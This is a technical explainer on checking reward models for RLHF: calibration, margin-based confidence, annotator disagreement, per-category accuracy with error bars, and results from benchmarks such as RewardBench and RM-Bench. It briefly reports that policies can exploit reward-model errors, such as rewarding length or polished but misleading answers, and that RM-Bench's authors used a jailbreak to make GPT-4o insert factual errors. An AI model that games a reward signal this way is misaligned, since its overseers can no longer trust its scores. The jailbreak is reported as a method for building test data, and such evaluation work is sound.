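# Checking a reward model's calibration and uncertainty: accuracy by category, calibration curves, accuracy against reward margin, and bootstrap ensemble disagreement

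## What a reward model predicts and what its accuracy leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score, which should be higher the more people like the response. Companies that build language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train a language model (the policy) to produce responses that score highly. Some use the scores only as a filter, generating several responses and keeping the one that scores highest. In both uses, the reward model replaces human judges on text that people may never read, and the policy can pick up the reward model's errors.

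Developers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose, measured on human comparisons set aside from training. This measure counts narrow and confident errors equally and combines all kinds of prompts. Four further checks give more detail: accuracy by category of prompt, a calibration curve, accuracy plotted against the difference between the two scores, and disagreement among several reward models that differ only in the sample of data used to train them. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that annotators choose about 80% of the responses to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being chosen. Running any of these checks requires knowing what probability a reward model predicts.

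### From pairs to probabilities

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with language models at the AI company Anthropic and pick the more helpful of two replies at every turn. Nobody in this procedure gives a response a grade. The scores have to come out of the choices, and the standard bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$, with $r$ for the score,

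$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The difference $m$ is the signed margin, and its absolute value is the reward margin. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the signed margin into a preference probability, the probability that people prefer $A$ to $B$. Confidence is the preference probability of whichever response the model ranks higher, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.

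Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. As *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, writes it, the loss is the average over all training pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 3.05 if it scores the rejected response 3 points higher. Confident errors produce by far the largest losses.

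The loss also explains why the output can be read as a probability. Suppose many people label the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose $A$. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. Its slope in $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero when the preference probability equals the share. For a 65% share, the best margin is $\log(0.65/0.35)$, about 0.62. A larger margin would rank the pair the same way but increase the loss. If everyone chooses $A$, no finite margin is best, and the loss keeps pushing the scores apart. Most datasets contain one label per pair, so each training pair looks unanimous on its own. A model can learn a probability of 0.65 only from similar pairs with opposite labels.

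Adding 10 to the scores of both responses changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the 10 cancels. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore give no ground for calling the first response better. Bai and colleagues call single scores "not directly meaningful", and when they tested their model for gender bias they compared differences between scores instead. The size of a difference does carry meaning:

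| Reward margin | Confidence | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the first unit raises the probability by 23 percentage points and the third by only 7.

The conversion holds for models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *WildReward* (2026) instead trains its model by ordinal regression, to predict a place on a rating scale, so no fixed formula converts its raw margins to probabilities. Platt scaling solves this by fitting two constants $a$ and $b$ so that $\sigma(a \cdot m + b)$ can serve as the confidence. In *CAMEL* (2026), the reward model reads both responses together and generates a one-letter verdict, A or B. The logarithm of the ratio of the two letters' probabilities replaces the signed margin and converts to a probability without fitting,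 though that probability may still be a poor one.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Two reward models can have the same accuracy but very different confidence on the pairs they rank wrongly. For example, two models might each rank 800 of 1,000 test pairs correctly, with a reward margin of 2, for an accuracy of 80%. On the other 200 pairs, the first model might have a margin of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55 in the wrong ranking, and the second a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.95.

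The cautious model has an average loss of 0.26 per pair, and the certain model has 0.71. The certain model is right four times out of five, but its loss is slightly higher than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every pair a probability of 0.5.

This difference affects both data filtering and reinforcement learning. A developer who discards every pair with a confidence below 0.6 removes all of the cautious model's errors and none of the certain model's. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the problem worse, because only the certain model's 200 errors remain from its pairs. In reinforcement learning, switching from the better response to the worse one on a misjudged pair raises the policy's reward by 3 points with the certain model and 0.2 points with the cautious model.

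Real models mix the two patterns. In *CAMEL*, correct predictions on the training pairs cluster at large margins and most errors have low confidence, which is close to the cautious case. Bai and colleagues report a model with 86% accuracy on a small set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Its errors included three made with high confidence, which the accuracy figure does not show. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was polished, thorough and misleading.

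*RewardUQ* explains that on preference pairs, unlike in ordinary yes-or-no classification, the false positive and false negative rates both equal one minus the accuracy, because swapping the two responses flips the label. It instead proposes dividing errors into confident and unconfident ones, where a prediction counts as confident if the plausible ranges of the two scores do not overlap.

Accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both for two versions of one model. Accuracy rose from 81.04% to 90.90%, while calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, fell from 10.62% to 5.18%. But they don't have to improve together, as the imaginary pair of models shows, so calibration has to be measured separately.

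### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can predict a preference probability of 0.5 for two reasons. People may be evenly split between the two responses, or nearly everyone may prefer the same one but the training data had too few relevant examples for the model to learn which. In the first case the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more data would not remove it, here mostly because people differ. In the second case it is epistemic, and more data could reduce it.

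The usual way to separate them, which *RewardUQ* sets out for preference data, starts from a range of models that the data leave plausible. Write $Y$ for the label (1 if the annotator prefers $A$, 0 otherwise) and $p_\theta$ for the preference probability under the model with parameters $\theta$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[Y] = \operatorname{Var}_\theta[p_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big].$$

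The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. If there are only two plausible models and both give a pair a probability of 0.5, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. A single reward model gives only one value of $p_\theta$ and cannot distinguish these cases, which is the reason to train an ensemble.

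This division relies on the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that each response has one true score and all the randomness is in the annotator's choice. Any uncertainty about the scores is then epistemic by definition. Some researchers instead let the scores vary randomly around a mean, which flattens the logistic curve and moves every preference probability towards 0.5 as the variation grows. The same spread in scores would count as a lack of data on the first view but could count as variety among people on the second, and the data alone can't determine which reading to use.

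### Hard pairs and contested pairs

The distinction matters most on subtle pairs, whose responses differ little in quality or in visible features. These come in two sorts.

In a hard pair, the difference that decides which response is better is easy to miss, but careful judges agree on the answer. An example is two functions that look the same except for an off-by-one error in one function's loop. The model should give the correct function a preference probability near 1, even though the difference in the text is small. The fault to look for is a confident preference for the wrong function. A probability of 0.55 for the correct function is too low, but it does little harm.

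When judges split on a pair, the reward model should predict a probability near 0.5. High confidence in either response is an error, but the pair still counts as correct if the model favors the response that won the vote.

One of the worst errors of Bai and colleagues' model resembles the first sort. The prompt asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College in several paragraphs but gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The responses look very different, so the pair is not strictly subtle, but the deciding error is as easy to overlook as the one in the loop. The model strongly preferred the wrong answer. This may be partly because researchers had written that answer by hand, while the training pairs contained only model-written text.

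Reward models may get benchmark pairs wrong because the pairs are hard or because they have no right answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested this directly on a small sample. Three annotators judged each of 50 tasks from the benchmark RewardBench, chosen from those that the paper's ten best models most often got wrong. The annotators' majority agreed with the benchmark's label 98% of the time. They were all senior doctoral students in language processing, so the figure describes careful experts with shared training, and majority agreement is weaker than unanimity. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the models' most frequent errors were matters of taste.

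Contested pairs are common in everyday preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously offered only aggregate labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Excluding pairs where every preference was slight, annotators chose opposite responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that verbosity was the most frequent cause. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Other recurring causes were format, taste and how annotators read a vague prompt. *Beyond the Binary* attributes such splits either to prompts that allow several correct answers or to responses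 that paraphrase each other.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry models on these datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. With majority labels from MultiPref, average confidence was 0.786 on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, 0.798 where annotators disagreed, and 0.820 where they held strong and opposite preferences. The slight rise may be chance, since the subsets are small (127, 178 and 74 pairs), but confidence should have fallen. On HelpSteer2 it did fall, but only from 0.751 to 0.722. Given the loss, training on every individual vote instead of the majority should help, and it did lower the three MultiPref figures, to 0.669, 0.663 and 0.690. But confidence dropped by a similar amount everywhere, so the model still did not separate the pairs that divided annotators from those that did not.

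A split vote may mean that some annotators missed an error, rather than that the pair is contested. Hurried annotators may divide 60 to 40 over the off-by-one error because four in ten overlooked it. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, errors and hallucinations in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and a closer reading would presumably have resolved some of these. Only careful judges or an independent check of the facts can distinguish such pairs from contested ones.

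The margin also measures expected agreement among judges rather than how much better one response is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) points out that a binary choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. If someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, we can't tell which preference is stronger. The Bradley-Terry model treats agreement as strength, so when every careful judge prefers the same response in a hard pair, the margin should be large even if they prefer it only slightly.

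### One annotator, five annotators

Suppose 65% of annotators prefer $A$ to $B$. The share who choose the more popular response, here 65%, is the pair's agreement rate. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a label as a random draw from the population's preference, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that mainstream reward modelling makes the same assumption, often without stating it. If the test set has one such label per pair, then on pairs like this one the label is $A$ 65% of the time. The best possible model always predicts $A$ and is right only 65% of the time, because the label depends on which annotator gave it.

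The ceiling on accuracy over a whole test set is the average agreement rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers a case where true scores follow a bell curve and annotators choose by the logistic rule. When the annotators' sensitivity is scaled to the spread of the scores for a prompt, about 67.5% of labels favor the truly better response. A reward model that recovered the true scores exactly would also be about 67.5% accurate on those labels, and might be mistaken for a mediocre one. When Zhang and colleagues scored models against every individual vote in MultiPref, their own 8-billion-parameter model reached 66.3%, while two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters reached 65.1% and 63.8%. A ceiling would produce close scores like these, although the smallest model also had the advantage of training on the same dataset.

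Many test sets use a majority label instead, and this moves the target. If five annotators vote on the pair, the chance that at least three choose $A$ is

$$10(0.65)^3(0.35)^2 + 5(0.65)^4(0.35) + (0.65)^5 \approx 0.76.$$

The same arithmetic for other agreement rates gives the share of test labels that favour the more popular response:

| Agreement rate | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
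|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 65% | 65% | 72% | 76% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

A model that always ranks the popular response first gains 11 points of accuracy on the 65% pairs when the test set changes from single labels to majorities of five. The margin that matches the labels also rises from 0.62 to 1.18, although the responses and people's tastes are the same. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a related effect in a comparison of language models with human coders who sort texts into categories. With the texts and the models' outputs fixed, replacing individual coders with the majority of three raised agreement between models and humans by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

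Scoring a model against majority labels can make it look underconfident, and the effect grows with the size of the panel. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers an ideal classifier that outputs the exact split of human opinion on every item. Its top choice always matches the majority label of the whole population, so its accuracy is perfect, but where people split 65 to 35 its confidence is only 0.65. By this measure it is badly underconfident, and to look calibrated it would have to stop reporting the true split. The paper concludes that majority labels are the wrong standard for calibration wherever people disagree. That is right if the model's purpose is to predict people's opinions, but less clearly so if the majority label stands in for a correct answer that some annotators missed.

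Keeping the votes, rather than only the majority label, avoids part of the problem. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of two groups of questions, one where the leading answer has 60% of the votes and one where it has 80%. A majority label hides this difference. But 60% of the votes means a 60% chance of being correct only if the leading answer is correct on 60% of such questions, which has to be checked against known answers. With three or five votes per pair, the share is a rough estimate even of annotators' opinion.

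### Dropped pairs and verified labels

Builders of test sets often remove pairs without a clear preference. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images as well as text, collected three judgements per comparison for its free-form responses. It excluded examples where all three annotators disagreed or the majority called a tie, and labelled the rest by majority. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them before studying them. Training data are often filtered in a similar way. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama team had annotators mark how much better the preferred response was on four levels, then merged the top two for Llama 3 and discarded the others. Liu and colleagues propose keeping such pairs and replacing $p$ in the loss above with a fractional label, 0.5 for a tie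 and 0.75 for "slightly better".

Dropping contested pairs can make an overconfident reward model look underconfident. Suppose a set of 1,000 pairs has 600 clear ones, with an agreement rate of 95%, and 400 contested ones, with an agreement rate of 55%. A reward model ranks the popular response first on every pair, always with a confidence of 0.9. Its expected accuracy on single labels is 79%, so it is overconfident by 11 points. Without the contested pairs, its accuracy is 95% and it looks underconfident by 5 points, because the filter removed the pairs on which it was 90% confident but only 55% accurate.

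Filtering by a few votes doesn't reliably remove contested pairs. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, three annotators will be unanimous about 26% of the time, and in roughly a third of those cases they will agree on the less popular response. A test set that keeps only unanimous pairs will therefore still contain contested ones, even though their labels look certain. Some disagreement also comes from the wording of the task and can be avoided. After *Multimodal RewardBench* rewrote its instructions to annotators, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

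Verified labels set another standard. *RewardBench* (2024) builds its pairs so that one response is better for a factual or plainly visible reason, and holds that a good reward model should choose it 100% of the time. The right preference probability on such pairs is near 1, and anything much lower is underconfident. For raw human labels, the right probability is the share of people who prefer the response. If 60% of a crowd notices the off-by-one error and chooses the correct response, 0.6 is exactly right as a forecast of the crowd's choices but 40 percentage points too low for a verified benchmark. A reward model trained on crowd labels learns to predict the crowd's choices, but developers often test it against verified labels.

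The two standards also give different results in practice. Bai and colleagues compared labels from crowdworkers, Anthropic's researchers and their reward model on about 320 pairs. The model agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had been trained to predict, and its largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of its time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training. In response, it introduced a larger benchmark that includes varied, unverified human preferences. Verified labels may not be the cause of the negative correlation, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

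In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a model has to pick the single correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50% and the accuracies are not comparable with those from pairs. Its Ties subset contains prompts with several correct answers. A model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the benchmark also checks whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the margin between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. A model that strongly prefers one correct answer to another loses points, even if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

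## Accuracy by category

An overall accuracy of 75% may mean 75% on every kind of prompt, or 95% on half of the test pairs and 55% on the rest. To find out which, a developer sorts the held-out pairs into categories and computes the accuracy in each. This takes the least compute of the four checks because it needs only the scores the reward model has already given. The hard parts are choosing the categories and telling real differences from chance.

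### Choosing the categories

Developers should choose the categories before they see any results. Among thousands of pairs, the model will always do badly by chance on some odd group, such as tax questions that mention a year. Anyone who looks for such a group afterwards will find one and think of a reason for the low accuracy.

Developers usually divide response pairs by subject, such as code, mathematics and safety. They can also divide them by strength of preference if annotators recorded how much better they found the preferred response. To divide pairs by similarity, a developer can measure the share of words the two responses have in common or note whether the same language model wrote both. A short script can sort pairs by surface features such as length, lists and headings, which helps show how much the reward model's scores depend on appearance.

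Strength of preference and similarity both help to find subtle pairs, but they find different ones. For example, two functions can differ by one character while every careful judge prefers the correct one, and two travel itineraries may be equally good without sharing a sentence.

Categories may overlap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses 16,038 human-preference votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The data include 5,195 hard prompts and 2,564 math prompts, and a prompt can be both. This overlap is a problem only if someone treats the categories as separate samples.

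### Error bars

Each accuracy needs a count and an error bar beside it. If a reward model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 70% on 100 pairs, the standard error is 4.6 points and the bar is plus or minus 9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 61% and 79%. On 1,000 pairs the bar is about 3 points.

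| Pairs in the category | Error bar at 70% accuracy | Error bar at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±5.9 |
| 300 | ±5.2 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±1.9 |
| 3,000 | ±1.6 | ±1.1 |

The difference between two categories' accuracies is less certain than either accuracy alone. If the accuracies are 70% and 75%, each category needs about 600 pairs before the 5-point difference exceeds its own error bar. The formula is unreliable near 100%. With 97 correct out of 100, for example, the error bar extends past 100%. Wilson's interval, a standard replacement, runs from 91.5% to 99.0% in that case.

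Two reward models tested on the same pairs tend to be right and wrong together, because most pairs are easy for both or difficult for both. The error bar on the difference in their accuracies should take this into account. Suppose that on 1,000 pairs only model A is right 60 times and only model B is right 40 times, so that A leads by 2 points. Treating the accuracies as separate samples gives that lead an error bar of about 4 points. Counting only the 100 pairs on which the models differ reduces it to about 2.

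### Resampling by prompt

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. A test set might contain 1,000 pairs built from 100 prompts, with ten pairs per prompt. If the model processes a prompt incorrectly, it may get all ten pairs wrong. In the extreme case where the model always gets all ten pairs for a prompt right or all ten wrong, the test set has only 100 independent observations, and the error bar at 70% accuracy is 9 points, not 3.

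Real benchmarks can be more clustered than that. To build *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models answer each of 1,097 seed prompts in four different styles. For each response, they then generated a prompt that asks for its style, along with two paraphrases of that prompt. Comparing the fitting response with the other three under each prompt gives 36 comparisons per seed prompt, or 39,492 in all. At 70% accuracy, the formula gives an error bar of 0.45 points if all 39,492 comparisons count as independent, but 2.7 points if each seed prompt counts only once. The correct error bar lies between the two and depends on how strongly the 36 results for each seed prompt are correlated.

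The developer can estimate the error bar on each category's accuracy without a formula by resampling the test set. The developer draws prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and includes all of a prompt's pairs each time it is drawn. The developer then recomputes the accuracy in every category and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The error bar for each category is the range containing the middle 95% of its results. If a few annotators supplied most of the labels, the developer can resample annotators instead of prompts.

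This bootstrap resamples the test set and keeps the reward model fixed, whereas a bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a different resample of the training data. The error bar therefore describes how much the model's accuracy would vary across test sets of the same kind, not how much a retrained model would differ.

### Many categories at once

If 20 separate categories all have the same true accuracy, the chance that at least one of their 95% error bars excludes it is 64%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of categories. For 20 categories, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the error bar for 70% accuracy on 100 pairs grows from 9 to 14 points. Another remedy is to treat a surprising result as tentative until it is tested on new pairs.

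In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the reward model Athene-RM-8B ranked 71.9% of Japanese pairs correctly, compared with 64.6% of all pairs. The model may be better at Japanese, but this test set doesn't establish it. The decimals of the published accuracies imply that the Japanese category had 217 pairs after ties were removed. With that many pairs, a gap this wide would arise by chance about once in 40 tries. But Japanese had the highest accuracy of seven languages, and the correction for seven comparisons requires a probability of about 1 in 140 or lower.

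### Accuracy by subject in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* divides 1,865 prompts into six subsets. In all but Ties, the reward model chooses among four responses. The table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leading model in the paper's 2025 list, with error bars from the formula above, and the highest score among the 21 listed models.

| Subset | Prompts | Leading model (%) | Error bar | Highest score (%) |
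|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | ±3.2 | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | ±7.3 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | ±6.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | ±1.7 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | ±1.1 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | | 90.6 |

The subset with the lowest scores adds a checkable instruction to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u, and only one of the four responses follows it. The same language model wrote all four, so their general quality is similar. Two-thirds of the listed reward models score below 50% on this subset. In the Focus subset, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question, and the leading reward model almost never chooses one.

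A model's four-way accuracy is lower than its pair accuracy because it must rank the correct response above all three others. In Zhou and Li's tests, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pair accuracy, 70.0%, but picked the correct response out of four only 49.2% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, its four-way accuracy would be 34%. It is higher because all three comparisons involve the same correct response, and a response that scores higher than one incorrect response is likely to score higher than the others too.

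The score also depends on how the wrong responses were produced. In the Factuality category, some came from language models told to make subtle mistakes, and others contained mistakes the models had made unprompted. *RewardBench 2* found that the unprompted mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. A benchmark containing only deliberate mistakes may therefore overstate a reward model's accuracy.

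The Ties score has two parts, accuracy and margin. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has several correct answers such as red, green and blue. A reward model scores the correct answers between 2.2 and 3.0, a spread of 0.8, and gives the highest-scoring wrong answer 1.9. It passes the accuracy part because every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. It fails the margin part because the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one is 0.3, which is smaller than the spread. If the highest-scoring wrong answer got 1.0 instead, the gap would be 1.2 and the model would pass both parts. The published score is a weighted combination of the two parts, so the error-bar formula doesn't apply to it, but resampling by prompt still works.

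### Category weights

*RewardBench 2* averages the six subset scores without weights, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The leading model's average is 84.1. Weighting each subset by its number of prompts raises that to 88.7, because the largest subsets are among the easiest.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. With equal weight on each category, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, averages 79.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages 78.4. When categories are weighted by their number of prompts, the Skywork model leads by 84.4 to 80.4, mainly because it scores 96.4 on Focus and Gemini scores 80.5. For a particular policy, the sensible weights are the shares of each kind of prompt it will receive, so neither average is more correct in general. The lowest category score is also worth reporting beside the average, since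 *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found low category scores a better guide to training results.

The same category name can refer to different tests in different benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 94.0% on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, where it has to tell appropriate refusals from inappropriate compliance. It scores only 73.2% on the safety prompts of RMGAP, even though guessing would yield 50% on RMGAP and 25% on RewardBench 2. The RMGAP prompts only sound alarming and all the responses are harmless, so the task is to pick the response whose style fits the request. Likewise, the reasoning category of RMGAP, where the same model scores 65.9%, contains solutions that were checked for correctness and differ in style, so a low score there is not evidence that the model is weak at mathematics.

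### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models it released in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It reported accuracy separately for each of the four ratings that annotators could give to the strength of a preference:

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
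|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

Accuracy falls with every step down in preference strength. For the safety model on its own pairs, it drops from 94.3% to little better than guessing. Meta attributed the fall to annotators' subjectivity and the fine differences between similar responses, and noted that annotators agreed with one another more often on distinct responses. Training may have widened the range somewhat, because Meta added a term to the loss that requires a larger gap between the scores when the stated preference is strong. This term improved the helpfulness model mainly on pairs that were easy to separate.

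Most of this is not visible in the last column, which gives overall accuracy. The safety model scores 64.5% on its own test pairs and the helpfulness model scores 63.2% on its own, a difference of 1.3 points. If the four ratings counted equally, the averages would be 72.9% and about 66%, a difference of 7 points. The overall figures are lower and closer together because the test sets contain many weak preferences.

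Comparing two models on the same pairs helps to distinguish bad labels from a bad model. On helpfulness pairs with a significant difference, the safety model scores 64.6% and the helpfulness model scores 80.7%, so noisy labels can't be the main reason for the safety model's lower accuracy. On pairs with a negligible difference, they score 52.2% and 54.7% respectively. Both models may be close to the best possible accuracy on these pairs, or both may be missing something that a better model would find.

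### Similar responses and shorter winners

Accuracy may not decline as it did for Llama 2 when pairs are grouped by how similar the responses are instead of how strong the preference is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports accuracy on a subset of Chatbot Arena pairs with similar responses. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the 13 trained reward models compared, scores 66.6% overall and 65.8% on similar responses. None of the other twelve drops by more than 2 points, and four score slightly higher on the similar pairs. One likely reason is that the full set is already difficult, since its responses come from 20 language models that were all strong for 2024 and were chosen partly to make their answers hard to rank. Another is that users may have clear preferences between similar answers, as with the two functions.

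Length has a much larger effect. In the same comparison, some models lose more than 20 points on pairs where the shorter response won:

| Reward model | All pairs | Similar responses | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 65.8 | 55.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9 | 64.1 | 39.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0 | 62.1 | 39.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8 | 61.3 | 6.1 |

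The baseline in the bottom row appears, from its name and scores, to favour the longer response. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher than that of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and only 7 points below the best. Of these figures, only those in the column for shorter winners show that it ignores the content.

That column is easy to misread because it selects pairs by which response won. Suppose length is the only difference that matters between two kinds of response, and 60% of people prefer the longer one. The best possible model always picks the longer response, so its accuracy is 60% on all pairs, 100% on pairs where the longer response won, and 0% on pairs where the shorter one won. A score below 50% on pairs where the shorter response won therefore shows that a model relies on length or something correlated with it, but not that it relies on length too much. To judge that, a developer can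 group pairs by the difference in length, regardless of which response won, and compare how often the model and the annotators choose the longer one.

### Small errors against changes of style

With verified labels, we can separate a reward model's preference for style from people's taste. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat and scored them with a public reward model. The correct version, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but the score only fell to 4.47. Adding a few words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

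The benchmark applies this idea to 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. For the chat prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct response, used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors, and had people check both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

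Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups. In the easy group the correct response has the richer style, in the normal group the styles match, and in the hard group the incorrect response has the richer style. A reward model that scored responses only on style would have an accuracy of 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. The difference between easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects the model's scores, while normal accuracy better measures sensitivity to content.

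Skywork-Reward, among the best reward models of 2024, averaged about 70% overall but scored 46.6% on hard comparisons, which means that style outweighed the error in slightly more than half of them. Not all later models have done better. In 2025, *RewardBench 2* ran RM-Bench on 17 reward models of its own, and the highest average was 71.2%, although those models were built for controlled comparisons rather than for top scores.

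The chat category controls style imperfectly. In plain text, the incorrect detailed responses average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the correct ones 351, so a model that scores longer responses higher is at a disadvantage even when the styles supposedly match. In mathematics and code the lengths are nearly equal, but the correct and incorrect solutions may differ by much more than one small mistake, since each is a separate attempt. The chat category also has only 129 prompts, with three comparisons each for hard accuracy. The error bar on that accuracy would be 5 points if all 387 comparisons were independent and almost 9 if the three for each prompt always had the same result.

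### Two labels or three

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity without ranking any pairs of responses. A reward model computes its score from a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Huo and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict human ratings from those numbers. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has an easy version with two labels per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version that adds a middle label, such as "minorly harmful".

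GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B has the best average accuracy of the reward models in both versions, with 79.6% on the easy one and 67.0% on the hard one. Its accuracy on correctness drops from 72.6% to 51.5%, while its accuracy on helpfulness hardly changes. Huo and colleagues conclude that subtle preferences are harder to capture. Part of the drop in the average occurs because the easy version has two labels and the hard one has three, so guessing among equally common labels is right half of the time in the first and a third of the time in the second. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the average falls less, from 59 to about 50.

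The labels aren't equally common, either. Five of the 16 models in the main results score exactly 90.9% on the easy version of complexity, probably because the classifiers give every response the same label. If so, 90.9% is just the share of the most common label. These scores need to be compared with that share before they can count as evidence that a reward model can detect complexity.

Unlike a good score on pairs, a good score on MRMBench indicates only that the reward model contains information that distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. The reward it outputs may give that information little weight, so the model could still score a long incorrect response higher than a correct one.

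### Split judges and hidden overconfidence

Low accuracy on subtle pairs can come from disagreement among the judges as well as from the model's errors. The Llama 2 safety model's 55% accuracy on pairs with a negligible difference may be close to the highest possible given how often judges disagree on such pairs. On RM-Bench, 55% would be a failure, because one response in every pair contains a known error.

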